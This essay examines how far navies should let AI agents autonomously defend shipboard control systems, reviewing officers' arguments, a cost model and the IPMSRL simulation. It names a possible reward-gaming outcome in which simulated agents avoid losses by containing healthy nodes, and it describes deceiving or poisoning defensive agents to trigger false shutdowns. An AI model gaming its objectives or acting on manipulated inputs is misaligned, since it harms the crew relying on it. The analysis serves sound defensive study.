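# AI and autonomy in naval cyber operations: the case for caution in uncertain environments

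## Naval cyber operations and where AI enters them

Naval cyber operations are actions navies take in and through computer networks to protect their own ships and bases or to interfere with an opponent's. Computers run a modern warship's engines, steering, electrical power, navigation, radar and weapons, so an attack on them can disable the ship. *Cyber Warfare and Navies* (Demchak and Tangredi, 2025) surveys how the navies of the United States, its allies, China and Russia organise and equip themselves for cyber conflict. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the narrower question of how far a navy should rely on software that chooses and carries out cyber operations by itself when information is poor and an enemy is trying to mislead it.

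Suppose a frigate is patrolling near a hostile coast. It has switched off its radars and radio transmitters so that the enemy cannot find it by its signals, a practice called emission control. Before it sailed, a contractor updated one of its machinery consoles from a USB stick that carried malware. *Naval Cyber Warfare* (Lanouette, 2016), a Canadian naval officer's thesis, identifies USB sticks and the supply chain as two ways into shipboard systems that are not connected to the internet. The malware now spreads from the console to a controller that runs one of the ship's chilled-water plants, which help cool the combat electronics. Nobody aboard is a cyber specialist. The engineers see the plant stopping and starting for no obvious reason and suspect a bad sensor.

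Defensive software might detect the spread within seconds. It could cut the console off from the network, shut the controller down, wipe and reload it, or raise an alarm and wait for a person. Acting on a correct diagnosis would probably preserve the ship's cooling, but acting on a wrong one would disable a healthy plant, perhaps just when the captain needs the radar. A navy therefore has to decide which of these steps the software may take without human approval.

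### Defence and offence

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020) defines defensive operations by their purpose, which is to preserve one's own freedom of action in cyberspace. Offensive operations "project power to create effects which achieve military objectives". In practice, a defensive operation detects and contains attacks on one's own networks and control systems and repairs the damage. An offensive operation disrupts, damages or denies an adversary's computers and networks, or the equipment they control. Bombing a computer centre counts as neither, because the action itself happens outside cyberspace.

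The doctrine also separates offensive effects by degree. Degrading a system lowers its performance to a chosen level, disrupting it stops it completely for a period, and destroying it stops it beyond repair. In an example at sea from the trade magazine European Security & Defence, the United States reportedly carried out a cyber attack in early 2024 on an alleged Iranian spy ship to keep it from passing intelligence to Houthi rebels. Open sources contain little about how the attack worked.

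### How a warship controls its machinery

The attack on the imagined frigate targets its integrated platform management system (IPMS), which monitors and runs propulsion, power, steering and damage control. An IPMS is a form of operational technology (OT), meaning computers that control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) used for office work and communications.

The lowest level of an IPMS consists of sensors, which measure things like temperatures and tank levels, and actuators, which open valves and start pumps. Both connect to rugged computers in the machinery spaces, called remote terminal units (RTUs) or programmable logic controllers (PLCs). L3Harris' *Integrated Platform Management Systems*, a manufacturer's description of its own product, describes RTUs that collect the readings, check whether they are plausible and within limits, run automatic sequences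 and send orders to the actuators. A duplicated data network connects the RTUs to consoles in the control room and on the bridge, where people watch diagrams of the plant and give commands. The network cables run through widely separated parts of the hull, so that a single hit is less likely to cut them all. Any console can perform every function, given the right password and a proper handover of control. This is very useful to the crew after battle damage, but it would presumably be just as useful to an intruder with a stolen password.

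The software for automatic propulsion control and power management runs inside the RTUs. Shutting down an infected RTU therefore also shuts down any engine or generator logic it holds, whereas unplugging an infected office laptop interrupts only its owner's work. Disconnecting the RTU from the network is less disruptive. *Enabling Lean Manning through Automation*, by Chilcott and Kennedy, two engineers at an IPMS maker, describes a frigate design in which each controller forms a cell that keeps its critical functions running even if the network fails. But an infected controller still commands its valves after it is disconnected, and the consoles can no longer show what it is doing.

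### What differs at sea

A ship's links to shore are unreliable even without deliberate interference. *Zero Trust at Sea*, by Croteau, Landis and Srinivasan of the US Naval Academy, lists weather, radio interference, the ship's own mast blocking the antenna, and moves between satellites' coverage areas as causes. Damage can also split the ship's internal network, cutting one section off from another.

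Ships also go silent by choice, under emission control. A silent ship can usually still receive, but it cannot send logs or questions ashore, where much of the expertise is. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Afloat Network Defense Cyber Operations*, an undated project description, US ships with the Navy's standard onboard IT network rely mainly on a shore organisation for both detection and repair. Crews also cannot get used to silence quickly, because forces have come to depend on video conferences, telephone calls and email, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. However, *Cold War Era Emissions Control Could Protect Navy Assets from Cyber Attacks* (Doyle, 2022) reports the view of Martin Libicki, a cybersecurity scholar at the Naval Academy, that emission control may itself protect ships. It plausibly does so against an attacker who has to reach in by radio,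 but it does nothing about malware that came aboard in port.

A small crew also makes a ship more dependent on its automation, as Chilcott and Kennedy point out. *Information Management and HMS Queen Elizabeth* (2015) puts Britain's Queen Elizabeth-class carriers at about 60 per cent of the size of the American Nimitz class with 20 per cent of the crew, and attributes the smaller crew partly to the IPMS. With a small crew, fewer people are free to run a pump by hand when its controller fails, and few if any of them will be cyber specialists. Advocates of autonomy often cite this shortage of specialists.

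The equipment is also old and hard to change. Wilson, Menzies and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security*, attribute the weakness of OT to legacy components, assumptions that engineers made at the design stage, and the lack of full modern security controls. Many controllers lack the hardware to verify their own software, as Croteau and colleagues point out, and replacing them is expensive. Patching may require the manufacturer's help. Croteau and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the engine controls of a real container ship, the MV Isla Bella, need an emergency patch mid-voyage. The vendor connects by satellite through a restricted gateway, and the ship's security software blocks any change to engine settings while the ship is manoeuvring. A frigate under emission control could not open that satellite connection.

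### Where AI enters

Defensive software can do four jobs, and they differ a great deal in what a mistake costs.

- **Detecting.** The raw material is network traffic, event logs and readings from physical sensors. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, the report of a NATO research group's workshop, note that most detectors in use look for signatures, the known traces of known attacks, and so depend on someone having seen the attack before. The alternative is to model normal behaviour and flag departures from it, which is where machine learning comes in.
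- **Diagnosing.** An IPMS raises alerts for faults of every kind, and a stopped pump may mean a worn bearing, a clogged inlet or an intruder. Software can compare the alert with the network logs and estimate which it is.
- **Recommending.** Software can set out the possible responses, with their likely costs to the ship, and leave the decision to a person.
- **Acting.** Wilson and colleagues take their list of actions from a standard American procedure for handling incidents: contain, eradicate, recover. In their simulated IPMS, containing a device stops the infection from spreading out of it and also puts the device out of service. Eradicating cleans it, and recovering returns it to work. An agent may also wait.

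A false detection takes up some of the crew's attention, but acting to contain the supposed threat may leave them without a chilled-water plant. Waiting is also risky, because an infection at an early stage may need only a change of passwords, while a later one may force the ship to quarantine whole systems. Autonomous cyber defence usually means that software carries out the whole process, including the response, without a person approving each action.

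Attacks also proceed in steps. Wilson and colleagues use a widely known catalogue from the American research organisation MITRE, which divides attacks on industrial controls into twelve stages, from initial access to impact. In between, the attacker explores the network, moves from device to device, blocks the safety functions that would limit the damage and interferes with the control of the machinery. AI could help the attacker find targets by sorting through intelligence, gain access by searching software for flaws, and cause effects by choosing which device to attack and when. Cichocki, writing mainly about the merchant sector in *Artificial Intelligence in Maritime Cybersecurity*, holds that AI-assisted techniques have already made weaknesses easier to exploit.

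Lanouette thinks navies are unlikely to launch cyber attacks from ships at all, because most ships have too little bandwidth to gain anything by doing so. I think the target's condition matters at least as much, because malware inside a ship that isn't transmitting cannot contact its operators for instructions.

Developers of an offensive program for an isolated network have to decide in advance which choices it will make alone, so isolation pushes offence towards autonomy, as it does defence. NATO's doctrine also warns that side effects are hard to predict because military and civilian networks interconnect, and that an adversary who captures a cyber weapon can study it and use it against others, including its maker.

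### Rules, learned policies and language models

Ships already have a lot of fixed automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Chilcott and Kennedy describe a fuel transfer in which the operator picks the tanks, pumps and quantity, and the system carries out the whole sequence unless the operator stops it. Once an operator selects automatic mode, chilled water plants can start and stop indefinitely to keep the temperature within limits. "Smart" valves can isolate a damaged stretch of pipe without an order. Isolating a pipe resembles containing an infected controller, but a burst pipe is much easier to recognise than an intrusion. Chilcott and Kennedy consider automation a poor fit where someone has to weigh options by subjective judgement.

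An agent here is software that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. A simple agent may follow fixed rules. A learned agent acquires its behaviour through training, often by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives numerical rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones. Over many attempts, training adjusts the agent's policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does, to raise the total reward. The designers fix the list of possible actions, but nobody writes the rules for choosing among them, and those rules can't simply be read off the trained agent.

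Agents built on language models loosen that last restriction. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce plausible continuations. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools. The model writes a command, another program runs it, and the output returns to the model as text, which it uses to write the next command. An operator can state the task in ordinary words, and the agent may attempt steps that nobody listed beforehand. Its limits then depend heavily on its scope, meaning the systems and actions the operator has authorised, and on whether anything enforces that scope. Kott and colleagues, writing before such agents existed, warned that capable agents need computing power, space and cooling that mobile platforms may lack. Running the model ashore avoids this problem, but only until the ship stops transmitting.

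### Degrees of human control

With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. On the frigate, the software would propose shutting down the controller and an engineer would approve or refuse. With a human on the loop, the software acts while a person watches and can stop it. *The Future Of Maritime Interactions In The Age of AI* describes this as a way to combine fast responses with oversight. It contrasts this with a human out of the loop, where the system runs on its programmed parameters and sensors without direct human input.

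These labels fit individual actions better than whole systems. The same software might block a suspicious message unsupervised, isolate a console with an engineer monitoring, and need explicit permission to act on the propulsion system. A person on the loop also has little control over an action that finishes before they understand it.

### Three sources of uncertainty

An uncertain environment is one in which information is missing, delayed, false or unlike what the system's builders prepared it for.

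Missing or false information is the most obvious case. Croteau and colleagues give the example of a compromised sensor that reports the wrong engine temperature or fuel level, which can cause serious physical damage. The RTU's plausibility test does little to catch a false value within the normal range. CIMSEC's *21st Century Maritime Operations Under Cyber-Electromagnetic Opposition Part Three* argues that no one can assume peacetime accuracy will last long once a war begins.

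Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. It can occur even when every reading is accurate. Croteau and colleagues suggest building a ship's security policy by observing normal operation for a long period and then generally blocking anything unobserved. After battle damage, however, a junior technician may have to take over a wounded colleague's console and give commands never before given from that post. These commands would resemble an intrusion even though the ship needs them, so the design includes exceptions and emergency permissions.

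Deception adds an opponent who chooses the false information for its effect. Lanouette describes an attack in which malware in a warship's combat system relabels friendly contacts as hostile, which could lead the crew to fire on their own side. A competent enemy will try to cause the worst decision, which random sensor faults would do only by chance. An enemy who knew what triggers a quarantine could fake the trigger and cause the frigate's defensive software to shut down the chilled water.

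### Two meanings of "brittle"

Writers on this subject use "brittle" in two senses. Wilson and colleagues apply it to the OT, where old controllers have few protections and this limits what a defender can safely do to them. Machine-learning researchers apply it to models that perform well under expected conditions but fail sharply, often without warning, when conditions change. A ship could have either problem without the other. Replacing the controllers would not fix a model that misreads battle damage, and a better model would still have to work through controllers that tolerate little interference. The frigate has both problems, so the model's mistake affects a machine that may not restart cleanly.

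## The arguments of naval officers and scholars

Advocates of autonomous cyber defence argue that only software on the ship, with authority to act, can respond to attacks in time. Attacks move faster than people can respond, and ships carry few cyber specialists and often cannot reach those ashore. Those who urge caution answer that war differs from training, and that software which learned its behaviour can fail without warning in new conditions, which the enemy can partly choose. Since a wrong action can disable the ship, they argue, a captain should be slow to let the software act alone.

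All of these premises could be true at once. An attack may be too fast for the crew while the software is still too unreliable to trust with the response. The dispute is therefore mostly about quantities, such as how often the software errs and how much harm each error does. Most of these officers and scholars write about target recognition, uncrewed ships or shipboard AI in general, and few write about cyber defence specifically, so applying their reasoning to an infected controller takes some extrapolation.

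### How fast attacks move

In *Algorithms of Armageddon*, Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021) argue that warfare often moves too fast for the brain to reach the right decision. Both are retired US Navy captains, and they point to past tragedies in which commanders lacked the right information in time. They mainly propose AI that helps people decide better and faster. Their argument supports using software to detect, diagnose and recommend, but it doesn't show that software should act without approval.

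The U.S. Naval Institute's *Don’t Be Afraid of the Robots* (2019) goes further and urges the US Navy to adopt autonomy more widely and more quickly. It argues that the United States had time to absorb losses and recover in earlier wars but will not have that time again. It therefore considers faster command decisions the greatest benefit of autonomy, and argues that a navy loses this benefit if it still passes every decision up to senior leaders. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Automation Will Change Sea Power* calls automation "key" to defeating swarms, many small coordinated attackers that together overwhelm a defence, and says cyber code could also swarm. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, likewise attributes military advantage to networks that sense, process and act quickly across the maritime and cyber domains.

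None of these passages includes a measurement of how long an intruder takes to get from a ship's console to its machinery. The closest support comes from outside navies. Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go* describes a US Army exercise with executives from 14 technology companies and officials from US Cyber Command. They worked through an imagined crisis in 2027 that grows into a cyber war against American military networks, and concluded that defence at human speed may no longer be enough against attackers whose AI adapts as it goes. But the organisers of a table-top exercise set the speed of the imagined attack, so the exercise can't confirm that real attacks move that fast. GovCIO Media's *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks* reports that the technology chiefs of American intelligence agencies also warn of attacks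 at speeds humans cannot match. The measures they are pushing, automated patching and stronger network defences, are mostly put in place before an attack begins.

Many attacks also start slowly. Murray (2026), in *High-tech boardings and old-school threats*, reports that US Coast Guard specialists found the biggest threats to American ports and waterways were often as basic as a phishing email. Those targets are mostly civilian, but the finding probably applies to naval systems too. A phishing email does nothing until someone opens it, and the malware on the imagined frigate could have sat in the console for weeks before it spread, though the last step from console to controller might take seconds. The speed premise is therefore strongest for the final stages of an attack, and a crew that used the earlier weeks well might never face those stages.

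Delay can also be useful. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, which isn't about navies and mostly concerns the legality of using force, accepts that human involvement takes time but argues that this time allows more accurate discernment. On the frigate, a few minutes would let an engineer walk to the chilled-water plant and look for a worn bearing.

In the Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, Mark Hagerott, a former combat systems officer on an Aegis ship, argues against the preference for speed. He traces it to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side wins. Boyd could assume that the person deciding was loyal, because American pilots almost never turned traitor. Software can be hacked, however, and a faster loop is no advantage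 if the enemy controls the software. A software flaw also affects every unit that runs the same code, whereas one disloyal soldier does local damage.

Hagerott still accepts automation, and the cyber risk it brings, where speed is critical, such as in missile defence. The Aegis system could operate his ship's weapons by itself, but he could turn a key to cut off the firing signal. Because the key was physical, he could veto a launch quickly and a hacker could not override him. An equivalent for a fast cyber agent would be harder to build.

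### Specialists and links to shore

Naval officials broadly agree that specialists are scarce. In CyberScoop's *Navy’s Anne Marie Schumann on matching cyber talent to mission needs*, the US Navy Department's principal cyber advisor describes a growing workforce gap. She wants AI tools to take over dull, repetitive tasks so that sailors can concentrate on complex problems, which presumably include deciding whether to shut down part of a warship's machinery.

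Another answer is to put the specialists on board. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Cyber Warfare Capable Carrier Strike Group* (2018) describes a fictional strike group under cyber attack with cyber teams embarked. The teams start a backup network that has been dormant and disconnected, and so is unlikely to carry the infection. The engineers switch every system to full manual control until the teams have examined the engineering network. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that any of this would work, and a carrier has far more people to spare than a frigate with a small crew. But the response it describes needs neither a link to shore nor an autonomous agent.

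Demchak (2026), in *Cyberattack-Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Navies*, challenges the idea that AI makes up for missing people. She calls AI "cyber's offspring" and argues that it brings its own risks and vulnerabilities, which somebody has to defend against. She considers having the right personnel key, and offers naval commands a rubric for matching people's skills to what resilient AI systems require. If she is right, a ship that installs a defensive agent needs fewer people to watch network logs but also needs someone who can tell when an enemy has tampered with the agent.

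An advocate could reply that those people can work ashore, where a small team might prepare and test the software for a whole fleet before it sails. That would deal with flaws the team finds in port, but it wouldn't help a silent ship whose agent starts behaving strangely during a patrol.

Babick makes the argument about links most forcefully in *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*. (The XO, or executive officer, is a ship's second in command.) Since a ship can lose its links without warning, he wants onboard AI to run locally, on hardware approved for ships, with no outside dependencies. Babick is a retired naval officer who now works for EdgeRunner, an AI vendor, so he may have a commercial interest in this requirement. However, Croteau and colleagues also describe shipboard links as unreliable, which supports his point about them.

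Running locally limits what the software can do. An article on the site of CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, calls large language models a "non-starter" for warships under emission control, because they depend on a fast connection to a data centre. It is referring to models with 100 billion to 2 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. It proposes smaller models on board that look up stored documents. Advocates who cite what the most capable agents can do ashore may therefore be describing software that cannot run on a frigate.

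The link also matters between attacks. Katie Rainey of the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, in GovCIO Media's *Navy Academics*, compares moving data and models to ordinary logistics, but notes that the Navy may have no internet to move them over. An agent that can respond without a connection may still need one to stay current, and the longer the ship is isolated, the more the enemy's methods may differ from those the agent was trained on.

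### Whether only autonomous software can respond

Fast attacks and distant help would not by themselves justify giving a learned agent the authority to act. A ship could instead rely on fixed rules, such as one that always blocks new programs from reaching a controller over the network. Navies could also make ships' machinery easier to run without computers. Hagerott recalls a device that his sailors called the "Get-Home Box", which bypassed the advanced electronics and let them work the steering and auxiliary propulsion with simple electrical signals. He concedes that navies can't practicably rebuild the manual skills to back up many of a ship's systems, so he asks for the basics: water, lights, minimal propulsion and a way back to base.

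This would get a damaged ship home but probably wouldn't keep it fighting. A frigate that has lost its chilled water can still steer, but its radar may overheat within minutes. For systems like radar, the advocates' conclusion is more plausible, provided the software's judgement is good enough.

### How war differs from training

In *Artificial Intelligence: Too Fragile to Fight?*, a prize-winning essay in the Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, Jatho and Kroll (2022) doubt that AI is robust enough for combat. They start from an American general's remark that if a gunner had to identify 90 per cent of vehicles on flash cards to qualify, a well-trained algorithm could surely do better. Jatho and Kroll answer that the flash cards test only part of the gunner's job. A gunner also judges why something is a target, has a rough sense of how sure to be, and copes with rain on the lens or a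 broken video feed. Researchers can train a model to match people on one kind of image distortion, but the improvement doesn't carry over to other kinds. The model also produces an answer even when a scene fits no pattern it has learned.

A detector for shipboard intrusions could have the same weakness. Traffic between a few controllers and consoles is much more regular than a battlefield image, which should make intrusions easier to spot on a normal day. But that regularity disappears after a missile hit, so a high score on normal days would be little evidence of how the detector performs then.

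Part of the 2022 essay is out of date. Jatho and Kroll were mainly describing networks that classify images, and they wrote that AI "is not an independent agent, but a more capable tool". According to *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), agents have since moved beyond laboratories and controlled exercises, and now plan and carry out complex tasks in both attack and defence. Describing all AI as repeating fixed patterns is no longer plausible. Reliability still worries the Navy, however. GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge*, an interview with Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner, still ranks the hallucinations of language models (false statements that read like true ones) among the main problems. Jatho and Kroll's warning about tests also applies to any kind of model, because training data, test conditions and assumptions can all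 make the results look better than they should.

*Don't Be Afraid of the Robots* replies that mistakes will happen and shouldn't stop a vital technology. It gives the example of submarines, which navies were still losing decades after widely adopting them, including the USS Thresher in 1963. Navies went on to build better ones. People also fail under strange conditions. Babick describes sailors who work six hours on and six hours off for weeks, and a tired engineer may misread battle damage too, so the fair comparison is between the software and that engineer.

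The submarine analogy is weaker for software than it seems, because Thresher's equipment failures sank one boat, while a flaw in shared software could affect a whole fleet. An enemy who found such a flaw could also wait to exploit it until it would do the most harm.

### Failure without warning

Babick argues that when software fails, the failure should be obvious enough for watchkeepers to notice before it becomes dangerous. He gives the example of a maintenance model trained on peacetime steaming that makes dangerously wrong recommendations in combat, when the crew drives the equipment much harder. He wants such systems to state how uncertain they are and to show the data behind each conclusion. He also wants a ship's executive officer to ask, before adopting any AI tool, what manual process exists if the tool fails and whether the crew can still carry it out.

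Designers can easily make software report that it has crashed or lost its data feed. Making it report a wrong diagnosis is much harder, because it would first have to detect that conditions had become unfamiliar, and its failure to do so is often the problem. Designers can add a separate check that measures how unusual the inputs are, but that check will sometimes raise false alarms. Babick admits that modern machine learning offers no natural safeguard here and says the real safeguard is the human in the loop.

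Jatho and Kroll have less faith in that safeguard. They cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988 after its crew misread the combat system, and they warn of automation bias and loss of skill. Automation may also remove the people who would notice a fault. According to War on the Rocks' *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* (2022), equipment failures become harder to identify when computers take over monitoring a ship's engineering, even without a cyberattack. An engineer who stands next to the chilled-water plant every day can contradict the agent using evidence that doesn't pass through the network, and a ship without that engineer may have nobody who can.

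Even so, Jatho and Kroll accept an "urgent need" to move forward with AI. They ask navies to stay sceptical of reported performance unless strong evidence supports it, to deploy AI only with safety nets, and to test people and machines together as one system. They also think a well-designed team of people and machines can far outperform either alone. Their views on detection, diagnosis and advice are therefore fairly close to those of Galdorisi and Tangredi.

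### The enemy's choice of conditions

An opponent can look for the inputs that a model handles worst. Jatho and Kroll discuss adversarial examples, inputs designed to confuse a model, and note that some researchers think susceptibility to them may be unavoidable with current methods. They compare these inputs to camouflage, which armies have dealt with for centuries, and conclude that a military can use AI if its doctrine and surrounding systems account for deception.

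An obvious defence is to compare several kinds of sensor. On the frigate, software could check the network logs against a vibration sensor on the pump, and an attacker would then have to fake both. Jatho and Kroll regard the benefit as an open question, because more sensors make the attacker's work harder but also add inputs to manipulate, and the number of possible deceptions grows faster than the number of valid inputs. The vibration sensor would probably help most if its reading reached the software by a route the infected controller couldn't alter.

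Tangredi made the case for speed with Galdorisi, but in Defense Daily's *Navy Experts Outline AI Challenges* he also asks developers to pay more attention to deception as accurate data runs short, to working with incomplete data in a conflict, and to auditing how an AI system was developed. These concerns are consistent with his case for speed, since a commander who depends on AI for faster decisions has more reason to worry about what goes into it. Auditing is relevant to the frigate because its malware arrived with a contractor's update. A defensive agent also comes from a contractor, and an enemy who altered its training would not need to attack the ship's other defences.

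Advocates can reply that an enemy has to learn what the agent reacts to before triggering a false quarantine, and that a navy can keep this secret or vary it from ship to ship. Secrecy helps only until someone steals a copy of the agent. Variation would also limit the damage from a shared flaw, but it would give the navy more versions to test.

### An invented example

Suppose the frigate's software checks a controller at regular intervals and an attack is under way in 0.1 per cent of the checks. The detector catches 90 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. All the figures in this example are invented.

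In 100,000 checks, 100 would then involve an attack, and the detector would raise the alarm in 90 of them. It would also raise 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 checks. Because attacks are rare, only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8 per cent, would be right. If the software checked once a minute, the crew would get about sixteen alarms a day.

Whether to act on an alarm depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is right, *C* the cost of isolating a healthy controller and *L* the cost of ignoring a real attack. Isolating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and ignoring has an expected cost of *pL*. Isolating is better when

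*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose *L* is 20. On a quiet patrol the ship can do without the chilled-water plant for a while, so let *C* be 1. The threshold is then 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, and the software should act on the alarm, even though it is probably false. In combat the radar needs the cooling, so let *C* be 4. The threshold rises to 4/24, or 16.7 per cent, and the software should leave the controller alone.

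If battle damage or enemy deception raises the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, only 1.8 per cent of alarms are genuine, and isolating the controller is worse than ignoring the alarm, even on a quiet patrol.

The software could also ask a person. Suppose each request causes a loss of 0.2 in attention, plus a loss *W* from the delay if the attack is real. The expected loss is then *pW* + 0.2. The table gives the expected loss per alarm for each choice.

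| Situation | Isolate | Ignore | Ask, *W* = 8 | Ask, *W* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol, 1% false alarms | 0.92 | 1.65 | 0.86 | 1.85 |
| Combat, 1% false alarms | 3.67 | 1.65 | 0.86 | 1.85 |
| Combat, 5% false alarms | 3.93 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

With the usual false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, asking a person is clearly the best choice in combat if the delay causes a loss of 8. If the delay causes a loss of 20, the attack has done all its damage by the time the person answers, and asking is worse than ignoring the alarm. The break-even point is a loss from delay of about 17.6.

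This result weakens the simplest version of the argument from speed. When an attack is too fast for people to respond, there is no point in asking them, but isolating still does as much harm as before. In the combat case with a very fast attack, the best choice is to ignore the alarm. Advocates therefore have to show both that the attack is fast and that the detector is accurate enough. In the combat case, cutting false alarms from 1 per cent to below about 0.45 per cent would make isolating better than ignoring.

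The example also counts against always requiring human approval. On a quiet patrol, isolating at once gives the smallest loss if the loss from delay is more than about 8.7. The combat case also assumes that attacks are no more frequent in war than in peace, which is doubtful. If an attack were under way in slightly more than 0.22 per cent of checks, isolating would be better than ignoring the alarm in combat too. At 1 per cent, an alarm would be right almost half the time, and the loss from isolating would be 2.1, compared with 4.0 for asking, even with the smaller loss from delay.

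Naval writers often warn against both haste and complacency, as NDU Press (2022) does in a review of the book *AI at War*. The calculation makes this advice more specific, because the right threshold changes with the ship's situation and one that engineers fix ashore will sometimes be wrong. The captain knows best whether the ship needs its radar in the next ten minutes, so there is a case for setting the threshold on board. This also fits the U.S. Navy's aim of pushing risk decisions "to the lowest level". If sailors could run the chilled-water plant by hand and this cut *C* in combat from 4 to 1.5, the threshold would drop to 7 per cent and the software could act, provided *L* stayed at 20. Hagerott wants manual backups of this kind as protection against too much automation, but they could also make automation safer to use.

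The example assumes that isolation stops the attack completely, yet a disconnected controller still commands its valves. If isolation prevented only half of the loss, the threshold on a quiet patrol would rise from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent, and acting on the usual alarm would become a mistake. The example also counts *C* only when the controller is not infected. Counting it in both cases would raise the thresholds only to 5 and 20 per cent.

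The person in the example always judges correctly, which is optimistic for someone who has seen mostly false alarms all week. If that person dismissed a quarter of the real attacks, the loss from asking in combat, using the smaller figure for delay, would rise from 0.86 to 1.11. That is still less than the loss from ignoring the alarm, but asking would lose its advantage if the person dismissed enough real attacks.

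### What professional argument can establish

Officers and scholars are good sources on some of these quantities. A chief engineer knows what losing a chilled-water plant does to a ship in combat, and a former combat systems officer knows how long a watch team takes to agree on what it is seeing. Their arguments also show that before a navy lets an agent act, it has to know how accurate the alarms are under combat conditions, how much damage a delay does, and whether isolation works.

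None of the essays reports how often a defensive agent on a ship misses an attack or shuts down a healthy system, and experience at sea can't show how a learned detector would behave in a kind of war that nobody has yet fought. The accidents Jatho and Kroll discuss show that people and automation can fail together, and the Army's exercise shows that experienced people fear being outpaced, but neither gives a value for *p*.

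## Simulation experiments on defending a ship's control systems

The cheapest way to measure a defensive agent's error rate is to have it defend a simulated ship thousands of times and count the failures. The experiments closest to the imagined frigate use IPMSRL, a simulator of a platform management system. Wilson and colleagues built it at BMT, a British maritime engineering company, and ADSP, a data-science firm. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded the work through the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme. The *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025), from Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led ARCD's work on defence concepts, reports over 100 contracts and more than £20 million of research in four years.

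### The simulated ship

IPMSRL represents the ship's controls as a network of nodes. The critical nodes represent the chilled-water plants and the propulsion system. The rest represent consoles, local operating panels, controllers and network switches, and an attacker can infect any of them. The switches form a double ring, so malware on one console can spread directly to any other console, panel or terminal unit connected to a switch.

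The simulated attacker starts with one infected node. At each step, an infection can advance through the twelve attack stages or spread to a neighbouring node. Each infected node acts independently, so three infected nodes can make three moves per step, while the two defending agents make only one each. Experimenters can set the attacker to head straight for the critical nodes, as an attacker who knew the network would, to move at random, or to combine the two.

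Alerts show the defenders how far the infection on a node had progressed when the alert went off. An agent learns nothing more about that node until another alert goes off or it acts on the node, which reveals the node's true condition to that agent alone. At each step, an agent can contain, eradicate, recover or wait, but on critical nodes it can only recover or wait. Actions can take longer against an advanced infection.

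An episode is a win, worth 1 point, once every node is clean and back in service. It is a loss, worth −1, as soon as the infection reaches any critical node. If neither has happened after 50 steps, it is a draw, worth 0. The agents also lose points during the episode, for instance for containing a healthy node, failing to bring a clean one back into service, or letting an infection grow before dealing with it. These penalties can add up to much more than the 1 point for winning.

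Wilson and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. It pairs an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The two agents had separate actors but learned to cooperate faster when they shared a critic. A million steps of training took about an hour on one modest computer.

### One episode

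Suppose the malware on the frigate's console sets off an alert immediately. One agent contains the console, then an agent eradicates the malware, and finally an agent returns the console to service, so the agents win in three steps. When every alert got through, episodes lasted 3.26 steps on average, so most of them probably went much like this.

If the first alert never arrives, the malware spreads unseen to the terminal unit beside a chilled-water plant, where it does set off an alert. The agents contain and clean the terminal unit, but they have had no alert about the console, so the malware can come straight back. If it then reaches the plant, the agents lose. If they keep the terminal unit contained until step 50, they draw, even though the malware is still on board and the unit is out of service.

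### Missing alerts

Simulation is well suited to changing one thing at a time. In IPMSRL, Wilson and colleagues ran thousands of simulated infections while varying only the share of alerts that got through, which nobody could do on a real frigate. They scored a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Chance that an alert gets through | Mean outcome | Mean reward | Mean length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
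| 100% | 0.9995 | 0.98 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 0.9962 | 0.95 | 3.9 |
| 75% | 0.9772 | 0.85 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 0.7913 | 0.07 | 23.0 |
| 25% | 0.5463 | −1.55 | 43.5 |
| 10% | 0.4927 | −4.07 | 49.8 |
| 0% | 0.4963 | −4.89 | 50.0 |

The agents coped well when they lost a quarter of their alerts but badly when they lost half. At 10 per cent or below, nearly every episode was a draw.

The mean outcome counts a draw as half a win, so it equals *w* + *d*/2, where *w* is the share of wins and *d* the share of draws. A score of 0.9772 could therefore mean 97.7 per cent wins and no draws, or 95.4 per cent wins and 4.6 per cent draws. Wilson and colleagues state that the agents won "over 97.5%" of episodes at this alert rate, which is true only if fewer than about 0.5 per cent of episodes were draws.

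The episode lengths suggest that draws were more common than that. If every episode the agents failed to win was a 50-step draw, their wins would have lasted an average of 3.2, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.6 steps at alert rates of 100, 90, 75 and 50 per cent. One would expect averages this steady if the agents either won quickly or got stuck. On this reading, they won about 95 per cent of episodes at the 75 per cent alert rate, but only 58 per cent when half the alerts went missing.

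Even a draw may harm the ship. With no alerts at all, the agents still avoided losing, with an average reward of −4.89, and Wilson and colleagues don't explain how. The agents could have contained nodes blindly, which would stop the infection from spreading but also incur the penalties for containing healthy equipment. If they did, they reached a draw by switching off much of the ship's control system.

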